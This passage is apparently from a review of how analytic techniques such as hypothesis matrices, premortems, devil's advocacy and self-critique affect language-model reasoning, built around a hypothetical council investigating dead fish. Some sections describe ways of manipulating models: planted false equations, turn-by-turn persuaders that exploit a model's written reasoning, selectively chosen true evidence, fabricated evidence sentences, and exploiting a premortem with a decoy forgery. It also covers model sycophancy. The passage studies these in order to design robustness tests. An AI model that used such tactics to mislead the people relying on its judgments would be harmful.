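The paper's most prominent figure, an average of 77.5 per cent, came from a model that the researchers trained. They took a Qwen model with seven billion parameters and used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training reinforces the habits behind the rewarded ones. The rewards covered correct answers, correct format and reasoning that resembled ACH. A council that rents a model can't train it this way, and the result provides little evidence about ACH as a procedure for a finished model. With the ACH prompt, an ordinary Qwen model of the same size averaged 67.5 per cent, and one that others had already trained to reason averaged 74.5 per cent. General training in reasoning might therefore account for most of the ten-point gap between the ordinary model and the researchers' model.

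The training had two stages. The first rewarded the model for following the ACH steps strictly, and the second gradually relaxed them. A model trained only on the first stage scored 49.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 52.5 for a plain prompt, and it trailed the plain prompt on the other two tests by 4.5 and 5 points. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to "rigid adherence" to the protocol. Defenders of ACH can't attribute them to careless use, because the model had learned to follow the steps closely.

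These results all measure accuracy. Some of the answers the decision model read were wrong, but nobody had chosen them to mislead it, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how the system would perform with adversarial agents.

### Letting the model choose its techniques

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models propose hypotheses, a step that the other systems skip. Its benchmark, HypoArena, contains 988 cases built from research papers, financial filings, reports on IT failures and accident investigations, with the conclusions removed. Fifteen recent models proposed hypotheses for each case, once directly and once with a library of twelve techniques, including ACH, premortems and devil's advocacy, adapted from a handbook for intelligence analysts. Another model compared the submissions in pairs, and the researchers converted its preferences into chess-style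 ratings.

Using the library changed the fifteen models' ratings by an average of almost exactly zero, with nine models gaining and six losing. Kimi K2.5, the worst model when all of them worked directly, gained 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, which had been among the best, lost nearly 60. More than 360 points separated the best model from the worst when they worked directly. Across all fifteen models, the techniques showed little tendency to help weak models and hinder strong ones, as the correlation between initial strength and gain was only −0.10.

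That average combines gains in some fields with losses in others. In financial analysis, IT failures and accident investigation, 11 of the 15 models improved, and the average gain works out at about 25 points. In biomedicine, machine learning and social science, 12 of the 15 got worse, and the average loss was also about 25 points. The investigative fields allowed any number of hypotheses per case, while the scientific ones asked for a single conjecture. The techniques may therefore have helped models cover more possibilities but hindered them when they had to commit to one. However, Zhong and colleagues found that in some transcripts a model had worked out several promising lines of inquiry but submitted only a few of them, a failure they call "candidate compression".

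The dead fish case resembles an accident investigation more than a biomedical conjecture, so this result is mildly encouraging for the council. It isn't evidence for ACH in particular, because each model chose its own techniques from the library. The judge also assessed how well grounded, insightful and useful the hypotheses were, not whether they were true. A second judge model produced nearly the same ranking but agreed with the first on only about two thirds of individual comparisons. The models working directly also didn't get extra computation to match the additional steps.

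### A rule that demands rejections

The most thorough test of a matrix so far is by Liu and colleagues, who argued that built-in reasoning gives too little protection. Their main benchmark consists of 200 cases from traditional Chinese medicine. A model reads a description of a patient and chooses the patient's "syndromes" from ten options. In a separate task, it chooses the underlying disease processes. More than one option can be right. The score for a case is the number of right options chosen, divided by the total number of right options plus the number of wrong ones chosen. For example, if two options are right and the model picks both and one wrong one, it scores 2/3. Experts labelled the right answers, so the score measures agreement with practitioners, not whether the diagnosis would help anyone.

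Under the protocol, the model rates every option against every item of evidence as "support", "oppose" or "irrelevant", and must name the item behind each "oppose". An option survives if more items support it than oppose it and at least one key item supports it. If fewer than half of the options fail, the model must review the evidence again before concluding. It then picks the survivor with the most support, or several where the task allows, and prints the answer as one line in a fixed format. The system also supplies medical reference material and makes the model reason through a set sequence of diagnostic stages.

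Liu and colleagues call this falsification, but the rule also counts supporting evidence. In the earlier example, hypothesis A has four items for it and one against, so it survives as long as the key item is one of the four. Hypothesis B has one item on each side and fails. The rule then selects A, as Bayes' theorem did and Heuer's scoring did not. It is cruder than Bayes' theorem because it ignores prior probabilities and, apart from the key item, gives decisive and marginal items equal weight.

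Liu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring half of the options to fail is arbitrary. If four of six explanations fit the evidence, the model can finish only by rejecting one that fits. When they tried other thresholds on a small model, requiring three quarters to fail scored slightly better than requiring half, 0.361 against 0.323 on disease processes. But they ran each threshold only once, and this benchmark penalises choosing too many options, which favours a stricter rule.

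They also prove a lower bound on the chance that the rule picks the right option. With ten options and ten items of evidence, the bound is above zero only if the model gets fewer than about 17 per cent of the cells wrong. At 20 per cent the formula gives −0.49, which guarantees nothing. Nobody has measured how many cells the models get wrong. The proof also assumes that errors in different cells are independent, which is doubtful when one model fills the whole table in one pass.

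### Gains from finishing, losses from the format

The protocol helped the models that often failed to produce an answer and harmed the ones that reliably did.

| Model | Usable answers without the protocol (syndromes / processes) | Syndrome score, without → with | Disease-process score, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.5% / 33.0% | 0.289 → 0.556 | 0.212 → 0.482 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.5% / 51.0% | 0.443 → 0.537 | 0.298 → 0.508 |
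| Kimi K3 | 99.5% / 97.0% | 0.496 → 0.576 | 0.556 → 0.524 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% / 100% | 0.551 → 0.464 | 0.523 → 0.411 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.5% / 100% | 0.481 → 0.365 | 0.455 → 0.335 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained about 0.27 on both tasks. When working directly, it usually used up its limit of 8,192 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) on reasoning and never reached an answer. It finished every time in 43 of the syndrome cases, and on those the protocol lowered its score from 0.866 to 0.781. The whole gain came from the other 157 cases, so it reflects the model producing an answer at all rather than weighing evidence better.

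Even that needs a qualification, because the protocol runs were allowed 32,768 tokens, four times as many as the direct runs. Liu and colleagues recorded how long each run took, but not how many tokens it used. About three quarters of the completed protocol runs finished faster than the fastest direct run that had exhausted its 8,192 tokens, so they must have used fewer tokens than that. In 17 syndrome cases, every protocol run was this fast and at least one direct run did not finish. The gain on those cases was 0.464.

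This shows that the protocol can bring the model to an answer within the smaller allowance. It doesn't show how large the benefit is, because the cases were selected for the protocol finishing quickly and the direct approach sometimes failing, which inevitably favours the protocol. The obvious check would be to give the direct runs 32,768 tokens as well, but Liu and colleagues can no longer do that because DeepSeek redirected the service to a newer model on 19 September 2026.

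The two Qwen models lost between 0.087 and 0.120, roughly 16 to 26 per cent of their scores. For the smaller model, both sides of the comparison had the same token allowance and the researchers ran each side three times, so its loss is firmer evidence than the gain for Flash. However, neither Qwen model is close to the frontier, and nobody has run the protocol on the strongest current models.

Kimi K3 nearly always answered, but its average syndrome score ranged from 0.245 to 0.636 across three direct runs. With the protocol, the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.218 to 0.007. This consistency would be useful to a council that has to defend its conclusion, although consistent judgments can still be wrong. K3's average syndrome score also improved, but the improvement is not statistically significant when whole runs are compared.

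A majority vote over K3's three direct runs was a simpler way to steady its answers, and it scored 0.631 on syndromes and 0.596 on disease processes, compared with 0.576 and 0.524 for the protocol. For Qwen3-4B, both a majority vote and a plain request to reason step by step beat the protocol on both tasks. These alternatives are the closest the study has to an equal-compute baseline.

### What the matrix itself added

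The protocol combines a matrix, a fixed answer format, reference material and a set course of reasoning. Liu and colleagues separated the effects of some of these using Qwen3-4B, which scores 0.481 on syndromes when it answers directly. Requiring only the fixed format lowered that to 0.240. Adding the reference material and the course of reasoning raised it to 0.392. Adding the matrix as well lowered it to 0.365, a change small enough to be chance. Without the fixed format, adding the matrix lowered the score from 0.388 to 0.334, which is less likely to be chance. On disease processes, the matrix made little difference with the fixed format and slightly lowered the score without it. Removing all the medical reference material made almost no difference.

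The part of the protocol taken from ACH therefore did not improve this model's accuracy and may have reduced it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the fixed format alone raised the syndrome score from 0.289 to 0.413, mainly by getting the model to answer more often, and the full protocol raised it to 0.556. Liu and colleagues did not test Flash on the full protocol without the matrix, so the matrix could account for some or none of the remaining 0.143 gain.

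Liu and colleagues accept that the matrix did not raise the score, and it is to their credit that they report this while a patent application on the mechanism is pending. They argue that the protocol's value lies in governance, because it leaves a record of every rating that a person can inspect. The value of that record depends on how accurate the ratings are. In their audit of a separate set of 539 insomnia cases, 93.5 per cent of the reasoning traces compared the candidates one by one. This shows that the model usually carried out the steps of the procedure, but not how often its ratings were right.

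### A test with false premises

Only one of the matrix experiments deliberately gives the model false information. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 243 mathematics questions to which Feng and colleagues had added wrong equations. They adapted the protocol by replacing the hypotheses with the equations. In the first stage, the model checked whether each equation used numbers that matched the question, related the quantities correctly, and was internally consistent. It rewrote any equation that failed. In the second stage, it solved the problem using only the equations that had passed or that it had corrected.

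The first stage flagged 1,944 of 2,165 false equations, or 89.8 per cent, and wrongly flagged 9 of 133 true ones, or 6.8 per cent. The false-alarm rate is based on few cases, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.6 to 12.4 per cent. These figures exclude 51 attempts in which the software couldn't read the model's verdicts. Counting those as misses lowers the detection rate to 79.2 per cent.

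On questions that the model could solve when given correct equations, wrong equations lowered its accuracy only from 98.6 to 94.7 per cent. An instruction to correct any errors raised it to about 96 per cent, and the protocol raised it to 99.6. The protocol therefore recovered the whole loss, but the loss was only 3.9 points, and a model that loses more may not recover as well.

About 94 per cent of the equations in this test were false, a far higher share than in an ordinary file. If the council's documents contained 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the check would flag about 45 false claims and 64 true ones, so most of the flagged claims would be true. A wrong "correction" might do little harm in the mathematics test, because the rest of the question shows what the equation should be. But a model that rewrote 64 true statements about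 a river could end up less accurate than one that had checked nothing.

Liu and colleagues never ran the protocol on questions with correct equations, so they cannot say how much it would lower accuracy in that case. Even the bare instruction to correct errors lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy slightly in that case. They also did not test the two-stage check without a matrix, or give the model a second attempt of any other kind. Across all 243 questions, including those the model couldn't reliably solve, the protocol with wrong equations scored 3.6 points higher than direct answering with correct ones. Detecting the wrong equations can't fully explain that difference, so some of the benefit probably came from going over the problem twice.

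A forged laboratory report would also be harder to catch than a wrong equation. The protocol might catch a forgery whose totals don't add up, but it can't detect one that is consistent with itself and the rest of the file.

The false equations were also fixed, whereas a real manipulator could respond to the model. Liu and colleagues cite a technical report by Mannby and Wang on persuaders that read a model's reasoning and answer it turn by turn. Against one of these persuaders, a widely used small model's rate of harmful revision rose from 12.2 to 98.9 per cent when its only defence was its own written reasoning. A verifier that showed the models the source evidence again eliminated harmful revisions, but one that only asserted the right answer left rates as high as 54.4 per cent in some models.

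Liu and colleagues take this as support for the matrix, which makes the model return to the evidence for every candidate. This inference is fair, but a persuader could also see from a completed matrix exactly which two or three cells to dispute. Liu and colleagues say their protocol includes nothing like this kind of attack.

### Newer attacks that could test a matrix

Two papers from November 2026 provide better attacks, though neither appears to test them on an ACH matrix. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) covers the selective use of true evidence, which none of the experiments above includes. Its attacks are narratives that argue for a conclusion the full evidence does not support, and the pipeline that writes them rejects any addition it can't trace to the evidence pool.

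In one control, the narrative argues for the same kind of unsupported conclusion as in the attack, but from evidence selected at random. In a second, the evidence does establish the conclusion. This second control helps distinguish resistance to manipulation from suspicion of every narrative, because a matrix that made a model suspicious of all of them would do well against the attack but fail the control.

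*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) covers fabricated evidence and provides 58,385 misleading sentences. Google's Gemma 3 model wrote them for two existing collections of claims to fact-check, five per claim. Researchers could add these sentences to the rows of a matrix and compare a model's verdicts with those it reaches without the matrix, using the same amount of computation. The matrix may well do badly, because under Liu and colleagues' counting rule, five planted sentences against a true claim would outweigh four genuine ones for it, even if all five repeated a single invention.

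## Premortems and considering the opposite

An analyst fills in a matrix before reaching a conclusion, whereas a premortem starts from an existing plan or judgment. People assume that it has failed and explain why. Considering the opposite is an older and looser technique, in which people look for reasons why a belief, or a number someone has given them, could be wrong. For a language model, either technique can be one extra paragraph in the prompt, so both take much less work than a matrix.

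### Klein's procedure

The usual premortem procedure comes from *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). Once a team has heard the plan, its leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes independently writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including ones they normally wouldn't mention for fear of seeming impolitic. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they continue until the list is complete. The manager later uses the list to strengthen the plan.

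In a premortem, the leader asks why a plan failed, as if it had already failed, rather than what might go wrong, as in an ordinary critique. The method is based on the idea that people explain an event more fully when they treat it as settled than when they treat it as a possibility. Psychologists call this way of thinking about a future event prospective hindsight.

In Klein's best example, the premortem helped more by giving people permission to speak than by prompting their imagination. The project was software for planning military air campaigns, and a man who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a fast shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. When a single model answers a council's question, there are no colleagues holding back concerns,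 so most of this benefit would be lost and only the effect of assuming failure would remain.

### What increased by 30 per cent

Klein cites one 1989 paper, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, for his claim that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, that the original finding was weaker. People who treated the event as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who treated it as possible, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons.

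*Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* (2026) distorts the claim further, describing the 1989 result as showing that the exercise "enhanced the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%". That result was a count of reasons, not a measure of skill at prediction.

### Mostly measures of confidence

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They had 178 university students evaluate a plan for locking down during an H1N1 flu epidemic, using one of five methods. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Neither change shows that the students became better judges of the plan, because there was no outcome to compare their confidence with, and losing confidence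 in a good plan would have made their judgments less accurate.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, in *Premortem* (2020), asked 53 students to consider a university's plan to make everyone change their email passwords after a suspected break-in. Confidence fell more among students who imagined that the plan had failed (a premortem) than among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. The latter two groups did not differ from each other.

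These falls in confidence could come from better reasons, or from a well-established bias. People who imagine or explain a hypothetical event tend to judge it more likely afterwards, even when they have learned nothing new. In a premortem, people explain an imagined failure, so the exercise should lower confidence in sound plans as well as bad ones.

Some experiments come closer to measuring results. In 2017, researchers at Michigan Technological University had 52 army cadets complete six timed field exercises in teams, half of them with a premortem and half with the army's standard way of checking a plan. With the premortem, teams committed fewer fouls, fixated less on one approach and took no longer. The same project compared premortems with imagining a worst case. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons among 72 people evaluating their own group's plan for an engineering task,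 but the premortem produced more among 82 people evaluating an unfamiliar plan.

The best evidence on quality is a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, described by Collins. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo. A panel scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both. They also found more of the hard-to-predict problems that planners had missed in the real project behind the scenario, which is about as close as this literature comes to measuring accuracy. But there were only about twenty teams, and their task was to find risks, not to estimate how likely failure was.

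Knowing about a risk also doesn't guarantee that people act on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, studied ten teams at the start of a year-long project. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. They often said the game was too complex, but few of them simplified the design.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports a similar gap across three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who made predictions about basketball and fantasy football, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it made no difference to whether people took steps to improve their results, such as doing more research or updating a prediction. It also led them to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad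 luck or the weather. That may be correct in basketball, since a forecaster has no control over the game, but it is more worrying for health goals. A judge who attributes a possible error to bad luck learns nothing about the reasoning that led to it.

### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people interpret new evidence about social issues they already have views on, and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In each, some participants were told to consider the opposite, and others were given materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both approaches reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Biased people usually believe they are already being fair, so telling them to be fair doesn't show them what to do differently.

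Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, applied the idea to anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number someone has just mentioned. They argue that a number brings to mind knowledge that fits it. A letter suggesting a 10 per cent chance that the factory killed the fish would make a reader think of reasons for a low figure. Their remedy, listing reasons why the number is inappropriate, reduced anchoring even among experts in a real-world setting.

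A follow-up study found that the effects of anchoring and of considering the opposite are additive. This suggests that the exercise shifts estimates in the opposite direction without removing the anchor's effect. That shift helps when the anchor is misleading, but if the 10 per cent figure came from an honest hydrologist and was about right, the same exercise would move the council away from the truth.

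### Thirty-eight ways to ask for a forecast

In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of such techniques on language models. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B to answer 100 yes-or-no questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of 37 other prompts added one idea to it.

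Without any special technique, the four models did not forecast very well. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, where lower is better and answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25. The table shows the estimated change in Brier score from the control prompt for selected techniques, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Technique added to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
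|---|---|
| "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many…" | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical base rate | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Premortem | −0.008 |
| Self-critique | −0.004 |
| Simulated debate | −0.003 |
| Ignore initial values (against anchoring) | +0.001 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them, select one | +0.033 |

Only the last two differ significantly from zero after correction for multiple comparisons, and both made forecasts worse. The published results seem to apply that correction twice, since they list an unadjusted p-value of 0.128 for a z-score of −2.56, which corresponds to about 0.01. The premortem's effect is not significant even before correction, with a p-value of about 0.14 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.019 to +0.003. The experiment is therefore consistent with a modest benefit but makes a large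 one unlikely.

The "premortem" here also differed from Klein's. The prompt told the model to imagine that a year had passed and the event had definitely happened, then that it had not, and to explain each outcome. The model never had to assume that its own forecast had failed, because it had not made one yet. A year was also the wrong interval for at least one question, which was whether a French weather station would be warmer in a week's time. People lose confidence after a premortem, but these models' forecasts became slightly more extreme, averaging 15.4 percentage points from 50 per cent, compared with 13.4 for the control. A one-sided premortem might well have had a different effect.

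The damage from Bayesian reasoning is surprising after so many examples in which Bayes' theorem gives the right answer. The reported figures suggest that the prompt pushed forecasts further from 50 per cent without making them lean further toward the true answer on average. For yes-or-no questions, the Brier score equals 0.25, plus the average squared distance of the forecasts from 50 per cent, minus the average amount by which they lean toward the true answer. The squared distance was about 0.036 with the control prompt and 0.063 with the Bayesian one. If the lean toward the true answer stayed the same, the increase in squared distance would have worsened the score by 0.027, nearly all of the 0.030 observed.

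This may be because the models had no documents to update on. The prompt required them to revise the probability after each new piece of information, so they had to supply the information from memory, and they could easily have counted several related considerations as independent evidence. A council with twenty documents would have information to update on, though it would still have to group documents that share a source. Proposing five answers and selecting one hurt the forecasts in a different way. Boldness explains less than half of the 0.033, and those forecasts also leaned less toward the truth.

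In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the prompts that had looked best and added prompts from other research and from automatic prompt generators. They also added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. A long prompt with all the techniques borrowed from human forecasting, including the premortem, changed the Brier score by −0.009, and the premortem combined with another scenario exercise changed it by +0.004. Neither effect was significant, even though the researchers had chosen the combinations based on results from the same 100 questions, which should have biased the test in their favour. The only significant effect was again harmful. A prompt by expert forecasters, which had the model estimate odds under several related assumptions, raised the Brier score by 0.023. The results for the reasoning models were much the same.

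The six models that Schoenegger and colleagues tested all date from 2024, and a stronger model might use the same instructions better. But Zhong and colleagues tested newer models in HypoArena and their results show little sign of this. Their library of techniques, which included a premortem, had no effect on average. Schoenegger and colleagues also tested only honest questions, so their results don't show how well any of these techniques would work against a manipulator.

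### Prompts against anchors

The anti-anchoring prompt in that experiment told models not to let initial values or assumptions influence them. The questions contained no planted anchor, so a change of +0.001 is not evidence that the prompt fails against one. The prompt made forecasts more cautious but no more accurate. They stayed closer to 50 per cent than with any other prompt, at an average distance of 11.9 points.

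*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026), a more recent paper, did include anchors. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in a detail that should not matter, such as an arbitrary number. Anchoring was the only bias that appeared in the same direction as it usually does in people, and the effect was strong.

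Additional reasoning did not reduce the effect of irrelevant details. Across all six biases, the reasoning models were slightly more affected by these details than comparable models without reasoning, by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the confidence interval includes zero. The experiment did not test very long reasoning, because Claude wrote about 620 tokens on average even when it could write 8,192, and GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 whatever the limit.

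One added instruction did seem to help. When Kraishan told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell on all five items that tested for it, though with so few items the result just misses significance (p = 0.057). More reasoning had no such effect, so extra computation is a less likely explanation. The instruction differs from considering the opposite because the model only has to repeat the number, not argue against it. Why the instruction works is unclear. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that models mentioned the anchor less in their reasoning on questions where it affected them only mildly. Perhaps a model that keeps returning to a number is already influenced by it, whereas listing all the numbers at the start leads the model to treat them as items to check.

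Kraishan's results for the other biases suggest that remedies designed for people may not suit models. In all seven models, four of the six biases leaned the opposite way from the human pattern. The reversal was reliable for framing and less certain for confirmation bias, loss aversion and escalation of commitment. If a model already overcorrects for its first impression, an instruction to consider the opposite could make it overcorrect further. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, also found that six open models mostly moved toward an anchor, but by very different amounts. The council would therefore have to measure the bias in the model it rents before choosing a remedy.

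### Prompts against user pressure

Techniques related to considering the opposite have had their clearest success against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. *SWAY* (2026) measures how far a model's answer shifts when the user's wording favours one side without adding evidence. A scaffold that led the model through counterfactual reasoning, in which it considered what would follow if things were otherwise, brought the shift close to zero in most cases. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic sometimes increased the shift.

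Lord and colleagues found something similar with people forty years earlier. Telling a judge to be unbiased leaves it to work out how, while asking it to consider the opposite gives it a specific question to answer. However, the tests in *SWAY* cover only questions with two possible answers, and a shift near zero shows only that the wording no longer affects the answer, which may still be wrong.

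Ordinary step-by-step reasoning protects less consistently. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) includes a supplementary test on 200 questions. On questions with objective answers, reasoning step by step made every model less likely to choose a wrong option that the user had mentioned liking. When the user objected to the model's answer, reasoning helped some models and barely affected others. The reasoning model o3-mini hardly ever changed its answer, but some of this resistance may have been a failure to correct wrong answers, because the test counted every change as sycophancy, even from wrong to right.

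### When the manipulator wants doubt

None of these experiments tested a premortem on planted false evidence. A premortem aimed at manipulation would need different wording from Klein's, perhaps "Assume that someone misled me about this file. How did they do it?" In the fish case, that question directs the model to who sent each document and what they left out. A model that had accepted the nine clean water samples might then look into the other thirty-one, or find the gap in the factory's sampling log.

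A fluent model can write a plausible account of deception for any file, including an honest one. If its accounts are equally plausible for honest and deceptive files, they have a likelihood ratio of one and should not change the estimated probability of deception. Writing one may still raise that estimate if models share the human tendency to find an event more likely after explaining it.

A premortem that lowers the model's confidence would suit a manipulator who wants doubt rather than belief. Suppose the council will stop the factory's discharge only if the probability that it killed the fish is at least 75 per cent, and an honest file leads the model to 85 per cent. If the premortem reduces this to 65 per cent, the discharge continues without the owner having forged anything. He could even recommend the premortem himself as a sensible precaution. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about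 premortems in government, warn that human participants may also use one to water down a plan or to drag out the process in a futile effort to remove every risk. They ran theirs quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record, but a council that has to explain its decisions could hardly do the same.

An owner who knew about the premortem could also exploit it more directly by planting a clumsy forgery *against* his own factory. The model would correctly identify the document as fake, conclude that someone was trying to frame the factory, and discount the genuine evidence too.

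A test with mostly deceptive files would not reveal these problems. In the invented figures below, a model initially assigns an 80 per cent probability to every claim, true or planted. One premortem lowers this to 60 per cent for all claims, while another lowers it mostly for the planted ones.

| | Belief in planted false claims | Belief in true claims | Brier score, half of claims planted | Brier score, one in twenty planted |
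|---|---|---|---|---|
| No premortem | 80% | 80% | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Premortem that only adds doubt | 60% | 60% | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Premortem that detects deception | 40% | 78% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Indiscriminate doubt more than doubles the Brier score when one claim in twenty is false, though it looks like an improvement when half are false. The lower rate seems more realistic for most files.

Researchers could test whether a premortem detects planted claims or only adds doubt by writing each case in matched versions, one where an important claim is planted and false and another where the same claim is genuine and true. The planted version must contain some trace of the manipulation elsewhere in the file, such as the gap in the sampling log, because otherwise no procedure could tell the two apart. Researchers would then measure how much further belief falls for the planted claim than for the genuine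 one, and compare that with the same difference after an ordinary second look of equal length. If belief falls equally in both versions, the premortem has only added doubt.

Another version should contain only true documents, plus a letter insinuating, without evidence, that someone may have contaminated the samples. A good premortem would leave the estimate unchanged, but one that adds doubt would probably amplify the letter's effect.

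The test should also require the model to name the document that misled it. If one of twenty documents is planted, a random guess is right 5 per cent of the time. If the planted document is one of the four the owner sent, a model that always guesses among those four would be right 25 per cent of the time. The test therefore also needs cases in which the owner sent only genuine documents and someone else planted the fake.

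## Red teams, devil's advocates and self-critique

A premortem relies on the judge's own imagination. The council could instead have someone attack its judgment about the fish. It could hire a red team, such as outside hydrologists who take their own water samples and try to overturn the conclusion. It could appoint one councillor as devil's advocate, to argue the other side from the same twenty documents. Or it could have the model criticise and revise its own answer, which is by far the cheapest option.

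These arrangements can catch different mistakes. The hydrologists might find out what the thirty-one missing water samples contained. A devil's advocate can only point out that the samples are missing. A model reviewing its own answer may well overlook the gap again if it missed it the first time. Outsiders such as the hydrologists also bring their own opinions, though, which the council may find hard to detect.

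### Assigned and genuine dissent

Most of the experiments on people involve small groups that have to agree on a plan. In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared three ways of doing this. In devil's advocacy, part of the group writes a plan and the rest criticise it. In dialectical inquiry, the rest draw up a rival plan from opposite assumptions. In the consensus method, everyone discusses the problem until they agree. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again.

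Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also favoured devil's advocacy over unchallenged expert advice. Valacich and Schwenk say in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research found both methods better than such advice. It remains unclear which of the two is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared them in 25 groups. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result, but the groups using it took longer to finish their plans. Open-ended planning tasks like these have no correct answer, so "better" means that raters judged the plans more favourably.

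The conflict methods may work by drawing out what individual members already know. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, found that groups using either method produced significantly better recommendations than their average member, while consensus groups did not. If that explanation is right, several copies of one model would probably benefit less, because they all have much the same knowledge.

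In all these experiments, the critics were told to object. Nemeth and colleagues tested whether it matters if dissent is assigned or genuine. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. In some groups, a third person argued for a high one, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were preprogrammed and identical in both conditions, yet the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for their original view. A second experiment, published in 2001, measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed. Genuine dissent did better than every version of devil's advocacy, including one in which the advocate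 was known to believe the assigned position.

Listeners had some reason to treat unprompted objections differently from those of a devil's advocate. A colleague is more likely to object unprompted when the group is wrong, so the objection is itself evidence. A devil's advocate would have objected whether or not the group was wrong, so only the content of the argument can count. But the content was the same in both conditions, and an argument is no weaker because an experimenter asked for it. A language model might not react as these listeners did, but the mere fact that a critic objects is not evidence if the critic was told to object.

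### Team B

The best-known red team in intelligence history had plenty of genuine dissent, which became a problem. *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), a report by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, reconstructs the case. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed that the agencies' joint estimates understated Soviet progress in strategic weapons, and in 1975 it proposed a "competitive analysis". William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, put it off, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to an experiment in 1976. Three outside panels, together called Team B, examined the data available to the agencies' own analysts, who became Team A.

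Two of the panels worked on technical questions, and the committee found their contribution constructive, with give and take on both sides. The third panel covered Soviet objectives. Its members represented only one segment of opinion, which the committee concluded had "predetermined" the outcome. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to argue against prestigious and articulate opponents. The panel also spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, although it had agreed to write alternatives to parts of the current one.

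Senator Gary Hart, in a separate statement, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort". According to Pulcini, in *Breaking the ONE*, contemporaries and later scholars have generally seen it in political terms too. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends Team B, reprinting parts of its report and arguing that some of the analytical faults Team B identified persist. The committee accepted that some of Team B's criticisms were valid, and it did not try to judge whose estimates were correct. So the episode shows how a red team can bring in its own bias, but not whether this one made the estimates more or less accurate.

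All three panels had the same legal standing and the same kind of access, so the third went wrong mainly because of how its members were chosen. The committee's remedy was to keep using outside critics but draw them from a broad range of views. The council would face the same problem if the factory's owner offered to pay for the hydrologists, or if a councillor who disliked the factory wrote the instructions for an AI critic.

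Controlled tests of red teams in intelligence work are hard to find. Researchers could test them directly by sending a random half of draft forecasts to a red team and later comparing the accuracy of the two halves, including any forecasts that the red team made worse.

### The generate, critique, revise loop

Such tests are easy with language models, because one can run the same question thousands of times with and without a critic. The standard form of self-critique comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). A model answers a question, then receives the question and its answer with a prompt to give specific feedback, such as which phrase to change and how. In a third call, it receives the question and all its earlier answers and feedback, and writes a new version. The feedback and rewriting steps repeat for a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the paper's experiments,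 or until the feedback indicates that no more changes are needed.

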